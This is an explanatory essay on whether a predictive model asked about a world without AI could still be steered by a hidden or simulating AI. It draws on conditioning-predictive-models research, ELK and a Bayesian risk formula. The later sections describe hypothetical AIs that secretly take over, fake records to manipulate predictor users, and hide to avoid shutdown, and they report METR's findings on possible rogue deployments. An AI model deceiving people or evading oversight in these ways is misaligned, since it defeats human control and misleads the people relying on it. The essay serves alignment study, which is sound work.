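# Can a Predictor Asked About a World Without AI Still Be Influenced by Hidden or Future AIs?

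## What does it mean to ask a predictor about a world without AI?

A predictor is a system that takes in observations and outputs their most likely continuation, with no aim beyond accuracy. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, start out close to this, because their developers first train them to guess what comes next in an enormous body of text. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have asked whether a very powerful predictor could do valuable work safely. An agent with goals of its own might deceive its makers to reach them, but a system that really is a predictor has no such goals, so the user's main problem becomes choosing what to have it predict.

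One suggestion is to ask the predictor what people would write in a world without advanced AI. The user describes such a world, and the predictor produces the text most likely to appear there. But the best explanation of a strange description may involve an AI. The predictor may give some weight to the possibility that the described world contains a hidden AI, or that the predictor's own data come from a computation an AI is running elsewhere. In either case, its output would lean toward whatever that AI wanted people to read.

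### A textbook from the year 4000

*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) gives an example of such a request under the heading "Patient Research". The prompt lists observations about the world, then gives the opening words of a document. In the observations, humanity bans machine learning research in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, software that performs optimization gets the same kind of oversight as aircraft software, and computers refuse to run unsigned programs. Humanity also spends 2% of GDP on the alignment problem. All this continues for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers announce that they have solved the problem and produce a textbook with proofs. Over the next century, engineers build proof-checking machines under strict supervision and use them to check the book, while independent researchers confirm what they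 can. The document then opens with "The contents of the textbook are:", and the predictor has to continue it.

Conditioning a predictor means giving it some observations as true and reading off what it expects to follow. An AI-free condition, such as the ban here, is meant to make the predictor describe a world without advanced AI. The predicted world is the one whose text the predictor is estimating, and it need not be real. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for AI that explains the world without acting in it, conditioning on a counterfactual requires only that the scenario be internally consistent. But a scenario that flatly contradicts the training data creates a mathematical problem, because probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined, so any answer would do. Jermyn's prompt comes fairly close to this, since a predictor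 trained on ordinary twenty-first-century text has excellent evidence that nobody banned machine learning in 2000.

One commenter on Jermyn's post thought the idea was science fiction because no computer could simulate entire worlds in detail. The same commenter partly answered this objection by noting that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts a protein's shape without following the steps by which it folds. A predictor could likewise estimate a textbook without computing every year that led up to it. But it could not write a better textbook than its own abilities allow, because conditioning selects among things the system can already produce.

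A modest version of this selection was visible in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) prompted it with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and got an essay explaining that there is no single solution, which is a fair guess at what a paper with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) and added an introduction heading, the model generated text that promised a full solution and began to outline one. As they point out, they knew only that they had elicited an article claiming to solve alignment, and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. GPT-3.5 had also been trained further after the prediction stage, so it is a slightly imperfect example of a predictor.

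### Why anyone would want the AI left out

A predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) illustrates this with paperclips. A predictor conditioned on somebody having a lot of paperclips will describe a person who goes to a store and buys them. A powerful optimizer given the same request might look for a way to get as many paperclips as possible, whatever the consequences. On this view, a predictor's outputs stay close to ordinary life, which includes a great deal of text by competent people. Hubinger and colleagues consider text by humans, even very unusual ones, likely to be fairly safe to read, and text by AI systems, whose aims may be unknown, likely to be unsafe. Their judgment that human writing can do only limited damage seems reasonable as long as no human can manipulate readers as well as a superintelligence might.

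An accurate predictor can still predict text written by an AI, however. In one test, GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI and credited it to "an AI writer" at the end. Conditioning on higher-quality work makes an AI author more likely. Given the record of an exceptionally strong chess game, a predictor should infer that the players were most likely human masters if the game is from 1990, but that it almost certainly came from a program if it is from 2022. The same could happen with research papers, and a brilliant alignment textbook would then be evidence of an AI author.

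If that author has harmful aims, it only has to publish work that would mislead its readers. The predictor's guess at such work can be dangerous even if the predictor is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and nobody should take that person's advice either. They also note that asking for the text of the real future is dangerous if future AI systems will be dangerous, and safe if they will be well behaved, but in that case things were going to go well anyway. A method meant to reduce the risk therefore has to steer the prediction toward some other world.

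Even a harmless AI in the predicted world causes a problem, because a prediction can influence what it predicts. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a stock will fall, the owners read the forecast and sell, and the stock falls. The forecast was accurate, but a forecast of a rise might have been too, and a system scored on accuracy has some incentive to favor outcomes that are easy to predict. One could ask the predictor to assume that nobody reads its output. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since other predictors in that world might predict the same output, and people might read their predictions. They conclude that the condition should exclude powerful AI altogether.

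A user who asks for next year's alignment research will get about a year's worth of progress, whereas two thousand years without AI give people in the predicted world a chance to finish work that nobody in ours has done. Jermyn also suggests sampling several textbooks, each from a slightly different history, comparing them, and running the proofs through checkers built in the real world. Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious about how far this can go. They roughly limit it to what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, say five years. They expect a predictor to attribute any result beyond the ability of every conceivable human society to an AI, whatever the user asks.

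### The camera and back inference

What a condition conveys to a predictor depends on where the predictor's data come from. The camera is the process that turns the world into that data. It can be a literal camera on a wall. For a language model, it is the process that produces the training text. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing reaches the internet, a program collects part of it, and filters remove some of what was collected. The rest becomes the training text. A user cannot ask directly about anything that leaves no trace in that text.

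The limits show up even in small requests. A user might want to condition on an article having appeared on the *New York Times* website but be able to supply only the words "New York Times", which also appear in hoaxes and short stories. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers attach a web address and date to every training document. This would help, but an address is also recorded data, which someone could have mislabeled or forged.

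A good predictor therefore needs some model of the world and some model of the camera. It infers which states of the world would best explain its observations, then uses those states to predict what comes next. Hubinger and colleagues call the first step "back inference." Their example is a report that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which strongly implies that the treasure is already there today. What the predictor infers depends on what it already knows. If a predictor with little information about Evan Hubinger is told that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A predictor that knew he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

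*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a case in which the correct inference can be calculated exactly. A hidden variable with eight possible values steers a language model as it writes, switching between values with fixed probabilities. The text never names the variable, and the experimenters pick values whose effects are hard to spot by eye. After every word or piece of a word, an ideal reader who knows the rules can still compute the exact probability of each value given the text so far. Researchers can compare a language model with this reader to measure how well the model tracks something hidden behind its text.

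In the textbook example, back inference has to fill in far more, because the prompt doesn't explain why humanity agreed to the ban or what the people who violated it were doing. The predictor has to supply the most likely answers itself.

### "No AI is reported" and "there is no AI"

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has an AI running its defenses. The AI contains a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect afterward. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to human judges. The danger is that some sequences end with the diamond gone while the camera still shows a diamond, for instance because a thief has put a screen in front of the lens, so the footage looks the same as it would after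 a successful defense.

The predictor's internal state would differ between the two cases. Christiano and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that it works by inference over a network of variables, some about the footage and others about the room, the thief or the wiring. It fixes the variables it has observed, computes probabilities for the rest, and uses them to predict the later footage. If it predicts a diamond on screen because of the tampering, those probabilities must reflect the tampering, but the user never sees them.

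If a user conditions on footage of a diamond in the vault, the predictor will consider every situation that could produce that footage, including the screen in front of the camera. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, meaning that the user can condition on "the camera shows a diamond" but not on "there is a diamond". Similarly, a user can condition on nobody having reported an AI, on inspections that found none, or on two thousand years of newspapers that never mention one. These are all things that people in the predicted world see or write, but the user cannot condition directly on the absence of AI.

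The wording of Jermyn's prompt doesn't rule out an AI system that nobody noticed. In the prompt, people observe violations of the ban, and none of those observed violations leads to a system with human-level abilities on a certain benchmark.

Installing many cameras that watch each other would narrow the gap in the SmartVault, and a prompt could similarly include many inspectors, newspapers and court records. Christiano and colleagues agree that this is worth doing but expect it may fail against a sophisticated enough plan. In a later variation, from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, so even a camera that nobody has tampered with records nothing odd.

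The obvious remedy is to extract the predictor's own estimate of whether the diamond is there. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. One could train the system to answer questions in easy cases, where people already know the truth, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones. But Christiano and colleagues point out that two quite different systems would do equally well in that training. One reports what the predictor's own variables imply, while the other works out what a human would conclude from the footage, so it gives wrong answers exactly when the footage would fool a human.

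Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a system that answers questions about weather reports. Developers can grade its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the reports include, but not about sunshine, which nobody has measured. The theorem shows that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. It leaves open that such training might succeed by luck, or that methods that look inside the system could do better.

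*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to condition a predictor on facts rather than reports. The proposed design would store an ordinary source as a record that a certain author wrote a certain claim, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate statement with its own probability. A user could then, in principle, pose "no such AI exists" as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting raw text into this form, but not a finished algorithm. They grant that the system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and they regard the problem of latent knowledge as only partly solved. Until it is solved, a question about a world without AI can only condition the predictor on reports.

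### How much a report can prove

How far a report should move a predictor is a question for Bayes' rule, which takes its simplest form with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one case for every four of the alternative. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* illustrates it with a medical test. One student in five has a certain illness, so the odds of being ill are 1 to 4. The test comes up positive for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 4 that a student who tests positive is ill, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting students gives the same odds, since out of 100 students, 18 are sick and test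 positive and 24 are healthy and test positive.

The same reasoning applies to the diamond. Suppose the odds of a theft are 1 to 99 before anyone checks the footage, and the camera always shows the diamond when it is there. If every thief would put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, the footage would look the same with or without a theft. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 99, no matter how sharp the picture is. If only one thief in ten would do this, the ratio is 1 to 10 and footage of the diamond lowers the odds to 1 to 990. The value of the footage as evidence therefore depends on how likely a thief is to fake it. The same calculation, with an AI in place of the thief, determines how much an AI-free condition achieves.

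### Two places an AI could be

A hidden AI is a powerful AI with harmful aims that exists in the predicted world but appears in none of the observations. Soon after Jermyn's post appeared, one commenter suspected that the most likely world to fit a very odd condition would be one where a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was staging the rest for the predictor to see. Jermyn asked why that would be more likely than humans having done something odd. The answer depends on relative probabilities, which an AI-free condition affects somewhat, because a world that outlaws powerful chips has fewer ways for an AI to come into existence.

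An outside simulator is an agent, in the future or elsewhere, that runs a simulation reproducing the predictor's situation or data. It need not belong to the predicted world. If the predictor assigns enough probability to its data coming from such a simulation, it may come to expect whatever the simulator chooses to put there, which is known as anthropic capture. Conditioning on a world without AI helps much less here, because any observation the user supplies, including a ban on machine learning, could equally well occur in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think conditioning is unlikely to solve this problem, which they say depends on whether the predictor models one particular physical camera or considers every process that could have generated its data. The Alignment Research Center describes how the failure might look. The system predicts honestly and well in ordinary conditions,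 but at some key moment it judges that the simulators are likely to step in and changes its answer.

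## How can a hidden AI survive a condition that excludes AI?

James Lucassen was the commenter who suspected a staged world. The Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers post their work, collects his remarks on the page *All of james.lucassen's Comments + Replies*. His exchange with Adam Jermyn, under Jermyn's post of June 2022, began with the practical worry that researchers in Jermyn's predicted world would probably also want to build predictors and ask them for help. If the user forbids this, the described world becomes even odder. Jermyn guessed that such a world would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, which would look strange but shouldn't stop anyone from solving alignment. Lucassen thought the staged takeover he had suggested was more likely.

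Part of Lucassen's reason was that the universal prior, a formal rule that gives shorter hypotheses more weight, is malign, meaning that it favors hypotheses whose predictions are chosen by agents with their own aims. Jermyn replied that a predictor gets its expectations from an enormous amount of text, and he saw no reason why it would prefer short descriptions. Lucassen's other argument doesn't need the universal prior. He assumed that the present world is safe. If a strange history is very unlikely to follow from the present, then much of its probability has to come from other pasts. Some of those are harmless, like the one with the religion, but Lucassen wouldn't have been surprised if they were almost always dangerous. Jermyn doubted this, but seven months later he co-authored *Conditioning Predictive Models* with Hubinger and others, which explains when a staged history would be more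 likely.

### Two improbable explanations

Their example is a request for alignment research from one year ahead. The user conditions on a full solution having appeared, and the predictor has to infer how such a document could exist. Human researchers may have solved the whole problem within a year, or a deceptive AI may have written something that looks like a solution in order to manipulate its readers. Manipulation by an AI sounds far-fetched, but a complete human solution within a year is also very improbable. Because the predictor has to take the document's existence as given, it can't reject both explanations and has to compare how likely they are.

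An investigator would reason the same way about someone who wins a lottery jackpot three times. Very few players cheat, but three honest wins are rarer still, so the investigator suspects fraud. A single win would not be suspicious. Similarly, a human explanation is far more likely for ordinary requests, but a hidden AI starts to become plausible when a user asks for something that people are unlikely to do by default. Unfortunately, such requests are the main reason to use a predictor this way.

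An AI-free condition rules out worlds in which companies build powerful AI and newspapers report it, but not worlds in which a hidden AI controls what the newspapers print. An AI that could arrange any observation would fit the condition, whether the observations are inspection reports, court records or two thousand years of quiet history. The condition also describes a history that people would be unlikely to produce on their own, which makes it less likely that people, rather than a hidden AI, produced the observations.

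### How likely is the hidden AI?

The comparison depends on three probabilities that the predictor assigns. The baseline probability, m, is the chance that a hidden AI exists, before the predictor applies any condition. The faking probability, s, is the chance that a hidden AI, if one exists, would make the stated condition appear in the record. Finally, c is the chance that the condition would appear in the record if there were no hidden AI.

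The condition can come about in two ways. Either a hidden AI exists and fakes it, which has probability m·s, or no hidden AI exists and the condition appears anyway, which has probability (1 − m)·c. When the predictor takes the condition as true, everything else drops out, and the chance of a hidden AI is the share that faking contributes to what remains:

chance of a hidden AI, given the condition = m·s / (m·s + (1 − m)·c)

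If m is 0.001, then out of a million possible worlds, 1,000 contain a hidden AI and 999,000 do not. This value of m is only for illustration, since nobody knows what a real predictor's baseline would be. If s is 1, all 1,000 worlds with a hidden AI fit the condition, whatever the condition is. The number of other worlds that fit depends on c.

| c | s | Worlds with a hidden AI that fit | Worlds without one that fit | Chance of a hidden AI |
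|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 999 | 1% |

The predictor starts by giving a hidden AI one chance in a thousand. A one-in-ten condition raises that tenfold, to 1%. A one-in-a-thousand condition is about as unlikely as the hidden AI itself, so the predictor considers it about equally likely that the condition was really met and that an AI faked it. With a one-in-a-hundred-thousand condition, the predictor is nearly certain that an AI faked it. The last row returns to the one-in-a-thousand condition but assumes that only one hidden AI in a hundred would fake it, which lowers the risk to 1%.

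In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, published on 1 September 2022, Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (under the forum names james.lucassen and evhub) cover the case where s = 1. They write n for the chance that a predicted world contains no manipulative AI before any condition, and x for the chance that the condition comes about naturally. After the condition, the chance that the world contains no such AI is nx / (nx + 1 − n). Substituting 1 − m for n and c for x gives (1 − m)·c / ((1 − m)·c + m), which is one minus the formula above with s = 1. They describe the effect as an update of 1 to x in favor of a manipulative AI, which means the condition multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. A condition with a probability of one in ten multiplies the odds by ten, and one with a probability of one in a million multiplies them by a million.

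### The floor set by the baseline

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the baseline probability of a hidden AI limits how unlikely a safe condition can be. If the condition is less likely than the hidden AI, the user should expect to get the hidden AI's text. In the formula, the two explanations are equally likely when c = m·s / (1 − m), which is almost exactly m when m is small and s is 1. Adding observations about later events to the condition doesn't help. If the AI already exists when the predicted history departs from the known one, it can fake whatever follows, so each extra inspection or peaceful decade lowers c and leaves m·s unchanged.

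Even if the user is quite sure that no hidden AI exists today, that certainty doesn't carry over to the predictor, and the user can't condition on it as a fact. james.lucassen and evhub assume for planning purposes that the real world contains no manipulative AI, reasoning that if it does, things have already gone wrong. The predictor can't make that assumption, so it gives the existence of a manipulative AI whatever probability its evidence supports.

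Even at the floor, the risk is one half, which is much more than most people would accept. How much risk is worth taking depends on what else the user could do. Lucassen and Hubinger's rule is never to use a condition whose probability is lower than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other strategy succeeds. Suppose the odds of a manipulative AI are about 1 to 1,000 and the best alternative has a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. The lowest acceptable probability for the condition is then about 1 in 4,000. At that limit, the formula gives a 20% chance that the text comes from a world without a hidden AI, the same as the alternative's chance of working. If the alternative has a 90% chance of working, or odds of 9 to 1, the limit rises to about 9 in 1,000. They doubt that anyone will need to go near these limits, and think it would require extraordinary confidence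 in one's forecasts.

Well above the floor, using the predictor can be much more likely to succeed than carrying out the plan. Suppose a research plan has a 10% chance of success if people carry it out. A user could instead condition on the plan having succeeded and read the results. If the baseline chance of a hidden AI is 0.001, there is a 99% chance that those results come from a world without one. This comparison favors the predictor because it assumes that results from such a world are always useful, but it explains why Lucassen and Hubinger want to use predictors despite the danger. The advantage shrinks as the baseline grows, and it is gone once the baseline reaches one half.

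How much a user asks for at once also matters. If a project has two independent steps, each with a 1% chance of success, conditioning on both together means c = 0.0001, and the chance of a world without a hidden AI is about 9%. Asking for each step separately, so that no single condition requires both successes, raises that chance to about 91% each time, or 83% that neither world has a hidden AI.

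james.lucassen and evhub point out that even if no AI exists at the start of the predicted history, one might appear later if the history runs long enough. A user who applied only weak conditions and asked for a thousand years of history would probably get a world in which somebody had built a misaligned AI, whereas ten years might be fine. A ban like Jermyn's reduces this danger, but it has to hold for two thousand years. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of somebody secretly building such an AI would add up to about 18% over that time.

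### Why an AI would fake a world without AI

An AI that has secretly taken over its world may have a reason to stage centuries of human research. james.lucassen and evhub explain the motive in a short comic monologue by such an AI. It reasons that there may be worlds where it doesn't exist, and that the humans there will predictably ask a predictor for a thousand years of alignment research. If the predictor's best guess is this AI's world, those humans will read what the AI has written and build what it describes, which gives it influence in a world it could never reach physically. Staging a thousand years of fake research would take very little of the resources it already owns.

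Researchers call this acausal influence, because the AI has no causal contact with the people it affects. It works because the predictor reasons about what the AI would do. Why the AI would care about such influence is a question in decision theory, and Lucassen and Hubinger name some possible reasons without developing them. The AI may suspect that its world exists only as someone's prediction, in which case the only real people it can affect are those who read the prediction. It may accept evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that in a big enough universe an agent's choices are evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere, which could give AIs a reason to do each other favors. Or it may reason as in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable judge of character tosses a coin, asks you for $100 because it landed tails, and explains that on heads it would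 have given you $10,000 if it had expected you to pay on tails. An agent that pays accepts a loss in the actual world for the sake of a world that didn't happen, and an AI that thinks this way would spend resources in a world it controls to gain something in a world where it never existed.

Many AIs might not reason like this. Hubinger and colleagues grant that not all malign superintelligences would care about fooling the people who use predictors, but argue that the danger is present as long as some would and the predictor knows it. In the formula, AIs that don't care lower s. If one hidden AI in a hundred has the motive and the rest would never produce the condition, s is at most 0.01, and the safe range of conditions extends a hundred times further down. The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on how many AIs would care.

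An AI could also leave no trace for the more ordinary reason that it fears humans would shut it down. Such an AI would hide whether or not anyone was asking a predictor about its world. A condition that says only that no newspaper has reported a dangerous AI would fit that world with no special effort from the AI. Getting humans to ban computer chips for two thousand years would take much more, and an AI that was only hiding would have no reason to do it. An absence of reports is the easiest condition to fake, but it is also the least surprising, with c close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

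### What the predictor has to know

A predictor can go wrong in this way without being superintelligent or having seen a malign superintelligence. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it only has to understand that such an AI could exist and might try to do dangerous things, which ordinary people already understand. They add that hundreds of human researchers, all doing their best to act as a malign AI would, might threaten humanity's existence.

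A good predictor should never assign zero probability to superintelligent AI existing in the world its text comes from, or in that world's future. Conditioning on things that humans are unlikely to achieve raises this probability. Hubinger and colleagues infer that predictions of malign superintelligent AI should always come before the first real one. "Always" seems a little strong, because the probability rises only if a hidden AI makes the condition more likely than it would otherwise be, that is, if s is greater than c. A request for tomorrow's weather report wouldn't raise it. But they are probably right that it rises for the requests that make predictors attractive, such as a request for a finished theory of alignment.

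Even when a hidden AI is likely, harm may be less likely. The formula gives the probability that the predictor attributes the text to a world with a hidden AI, but the text is only the predictor's best guess at what such an AI would write, and a predictor of human ability will guess badly. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that one prediction from a manipulated world means immediate defeat, and Hubinger and colleagues mostly treat reading such a text as always fatal. These assumptions are sensible when planning for a very capable predictor, but they overstate the danger of any single answer from a weaker one. Relying on hundreds of such answers would be riskier.

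### Could the AI guess the condition?

Jermyn noticed on rereading *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* how much depends on s being close to 1. This requires the AI in the predicted world to know in advance which observations people in another world will choose, and then produce them. If it has to guess, and its probability p of guessing correctly is much less than 1, the update in its favor is p to x instead of 1 to x, and could even count against it. Jermyn suggested making the guess harder. A user could choose at random among ten strategies that would all work, which would limit the AI to a one in ten chance of guessing correctly. The user could also choose among weather patterns, since perhaps a thousand of them would each push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction.

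Lucassen replied with a small calculation. Suppose a helpful condition has a natural probability of one quarter, and conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by four. Now suppose there are four such conditions, no two of which can hold together, and the user picks one at random. The AI's chance of guessing correctly is one quarter, the same as the natural probability, so the odds don't change. But the four conditions cover every possibility, so one of them was bound to be true, and the user would have had the benefit without conditioning on anything. If each has a natural probability of one eighth instead, the AI's chance is still one quarter, and the odds double. Conditioning on "one of the four happens", which has a probability of one half, would also double them. Jermyn agreed that randomizing reduces to using the least specific condition that still gives the benefit.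 Lucassen wanted something closer to a proof before giving up on randomization, since it might still help in cases more complicated than his example.

The point applies beyond randomization. A user might add a detail to the condition that no AI could foresee and nobody would bother to arrange, such as a particular sequence of coin tosses with a probability of 0.01. A hidden AI would match it only by luck, so s falls from 1 to 0.01. A world without a hidden AI would also match it only by luck, so c falls from 0.001 to 0.00001. With a baseline of 0.001, the chance of a hidden AI stays at 50% because random details don't change the ratio of s to c. The fourth row of the table is reassuring because s falls while c stays at 0.001. Getting that result requires a condition that a hidden AI would be unable or unwilling to produce but that could plausibly arise without one.

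Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that if the AI is less than certain to match the observations, the floor falls accordingly. So the argument still holds when s is 0.01 or even 0.0001, but it leaves far more room for safe requests. An AI that understood people well might guess roughly what they would ask for, such as a long period of careful research, and a broad condition is easy to satisfy in advance. Lucassen and Jermyn recommend broad conditions to keep c high, but those are also the conditions an AI could most easily anticipate.

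### What else could explain the condition

A predictor can account for a strange condition without inferring that something strange happened recently. In another footnote, Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who conditions on extremely good alignment research appearing in the present. The predictor might infer that a solution came out of nowhere, which would be very suspicious. Or it might infer a counterfactual world in which alignment research has been further along for years, so the result is not very surprising. The second inference would make the condition seem less improbable, and the prediction would therefore be less weird.

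The term c adds up the probability of every history without a hidden AI that fits the observations, including histories that departed from the real one long ago, such as Jermyn's example of a religion that distrusts computers. A user who estimates c by imagining the present world suddenly agreeing to ban chips will therefore guess too low. But as Lucassen points out, an AI took over early in some of those other pasts, which adds to the probability of a hidden AI. Which kind of history is more probable depends on how firmly the training data tie the predictor to the actual past. A predictor that lets history differ freely can account for the condition without a hidden AI. This is harder if it holds fixed everything it has read up to this year, because it then has to account for how the world changed from its present state.

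The predictor may also treat the user's prompt as fiction and continue it as a novelist would, because stories about a world that banned computers are much more common than worlds that banned computers. Or it may conclude that the text is a prompt, written by someone trying to extract a counterfactual prediction, and guess what a longer version of the prompt would say. Suppose, for illustration, that these explanations together have a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.001 each for a hidden AI and a genuine AI-free history. The hidden AI's share then falls from 50% to about 8%, but so does the genuine history's, and the other 83% goes to the fiction and prompt explanations.

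The user can condition on more observations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the textbook appear on several days other than April 1st, with technical reviews, reliable news coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements from alignment researchers. This should make it much less likely that the textbook is fiction. But a hidden AI that controls the record could supply all of this evidence, so its share of the probability rises again as the share for fiction falls. Hubinger and colleagues expect companies to stop predictors from mistaking a question for a prompt anyway, because nobody would pay for a system that just writes longer questions. Companies have no comparable commercial reason to solve the hidden AI problem.

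### Whose probabilities?

The formula uses the predictor's probabilities, which a user can only estimate. Hubinger and colleagues consider a predictor that has developed an advanced model of international politics and concluded that a major nuclear war is extremely unlikely. A user who thinks such a war is fairly likely might condition on one in order to set AI development back. Suppose the user puts the probability of war at 0.01 and the predictor puts it at 0.00001. With a baseline of 0.001 and s = 1, the user expects a 9% chance of a hidden AI, but the predictor's estimate makes it 99%. The better the predictor is at forecasting, the more its estimates may differ from the user's, and the difference can be dangerous even when the predictor is right.

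For predictions about the future, the user could ask the predictor how likely various events are before conditioning on any of them. Hubinger and colleagues think this should be enough to avoid the mistake. It is much harder for a counterfactual present, where everyone knows the event did not happen. Even for the future, the user would only learn c. To learn m, the user would have to ask the predictor whether a hidden AI already exists, and a forecast of what people will report about that doesn't answer the question.

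The baseline also changes over time. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues expected that it could be quite high by the time anyone had built a predictor strong enough to be useful, and noted that uncertainty about what other AI laboratories were doing might be enough to raise it. A predictor in 2026 has more to be uncertain about, because the leading companies have systems that the public can't examine. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that staff at the two companies had these fears, and that according to more than two dozen sources the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

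Stronger evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the companies' own AI agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing, and that they might have a reason to do so. But METR did not think these agents could take over. According to the newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, they lacked the judgment and reliability to keep such a deployment going under serious investigation, although METR warned that their means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly in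 the coming months.

The hidden AI in the argument has to be able to control what a whole civilization writes down. Agents that a determined investigator could catch are far from able to do that, so METR's findings are no reason to think that m is already large for the spring of 2026. The findings do make it harder to argue that m is negligible. A few undetected rogue agents could lead to something worse, and if the condition extends even a year or two ahead, the predictor has to allow for what their successors might do. Companies also disclosed some of their models' misbehavior only months after it happened, and a predictor that has read about those delays has reason to think the public record is incomplete.

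None of this gives a value for m, but small changes in it have large effects. If the baseline rises from 0.001 to 0.01, with s still at 1, the chance of a hidden AI rises from 1% to 9% under a one-in-ten condition, and from 50% to 91% under a one-in-a-thousand condition.

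## Which conditions lower the risk of a hidden AI, and where does each one fail?

The formula for a hidden AI covers only AIs that already exist when the predicted history departs from the known one. If the request concerns the future, people in the predicted world may also build a harmful AI later. A condition can therefore help by lowering the baseline or by making later AIs less likely. A probable condition also does less damage, because it keeps c high. Most proposals do better on one of these three criteria but worse on another.

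### Ten years ahead

Suppose a user asks for the alignment research of ten years from now and adds no other condition. Let m be 0.001 and s be 1, and suppose the predictor assigns a 30% chance that somebody will build a harmful AI in that time. If we again count any world with a harmful AI as a bad result, whoever wrote the text, the total risk is 30%, nearly all of it from AIs that don't exist yet.

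The simplest remedy is to predict less far ahead. If the risk is the same every year, 30% over a decade is about 3.5% a year, so asking for next year's research brings the total under 4%. A short horizon doesn't change c, because no unlikely event has to happen for next year to arrive, and it doesn't change the baseline either. But the user gives up research time, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against making up for it by asking for more within the year. That leads back to the request for a full solution within a year, where a hidden AI becomes a plausible author.

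Jermyn suggested milder requests in July 2022. The user could condition on researchers spending more of their time on the problems that seem most important, or ask for a note, dated five years in the future, in which a well-known researcher explains what he wishes he had worked on. Researchers write such notes anyway, so c stays close to 1.

To look further ahead, the user can condition on an event that slows AI development. Hubinger and colleagues' examples include a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing and a catastrophic solar flare. They also include an all-out nuclear war, provided that enough alignment researchers survive to keep working for a long time. The events don't have to be desirable. As james.lucassen and evhub point out, the user needs only the text, so a plan that solves alignment on paper is a success even if the people in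 the predicted world could never carry it out.

Suppose a disaster would cut the chance of a later AI from 30% to 3%. How much it helps depends on how likely it is:

| Condition | c | Hidden AI | AI built later | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| Disaster | 0.01 | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| Rarer disaster | 0.001 | 50% | 1.5% | 52% |

Conditioning on the first disaster is well worthwhile. It multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by a hundred, but those odds were tiny, so the added risk is much smaller than the reduction in risk from later AIs. The rarer disaster would slow AI just as much, but conditioning on it leaves the user worse off than using no condition. In this example, conditioning on a disaster helps only if its probability is above about 0.26%.

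That point depends on the baseline. If m is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 1% disaster gives a total risk of 52%, against 31% with no condition. So the same request could be a sensible precaution or a serious mistake, depending on m, which the user doesn't know. The user can keep c higher by conditioning on a decade of scarce chips without giving a reason, because the predictor then adds up the probabilities of all the wars, earthquakes and trade disputes that might cause the shortage. But the most likely causes will tend to be the mild ones, which also slow AI the least.

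### Bans, and the order of events

A ban on AI research, or a culture that turns against it, lowers the risk in the same way a disaster does. It can last much longer, which is why Jermyn used one for his textbook from the year 4000, but people have to adopt and maintain it. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* notes more generally that each condition added to exclude deceptive agents can move the predicted world further from the worlds the predictor considers likely.

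Jermyn's July 2022 proposals are more modest than the textbook. He assumed a predictor that can't handle a rewritten past, so every condition must concern events after its training text ends. His first example is a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. The ban wouldn't be very surprising, given the country's long record of protectionism. Most of these chips are designed in the US and made abroad, so production would fall behind for a few years while new factories were built. His second example is a religion that sees dignity only in the products of human work and steers civilization away from AI, perhaps toward exploring space.

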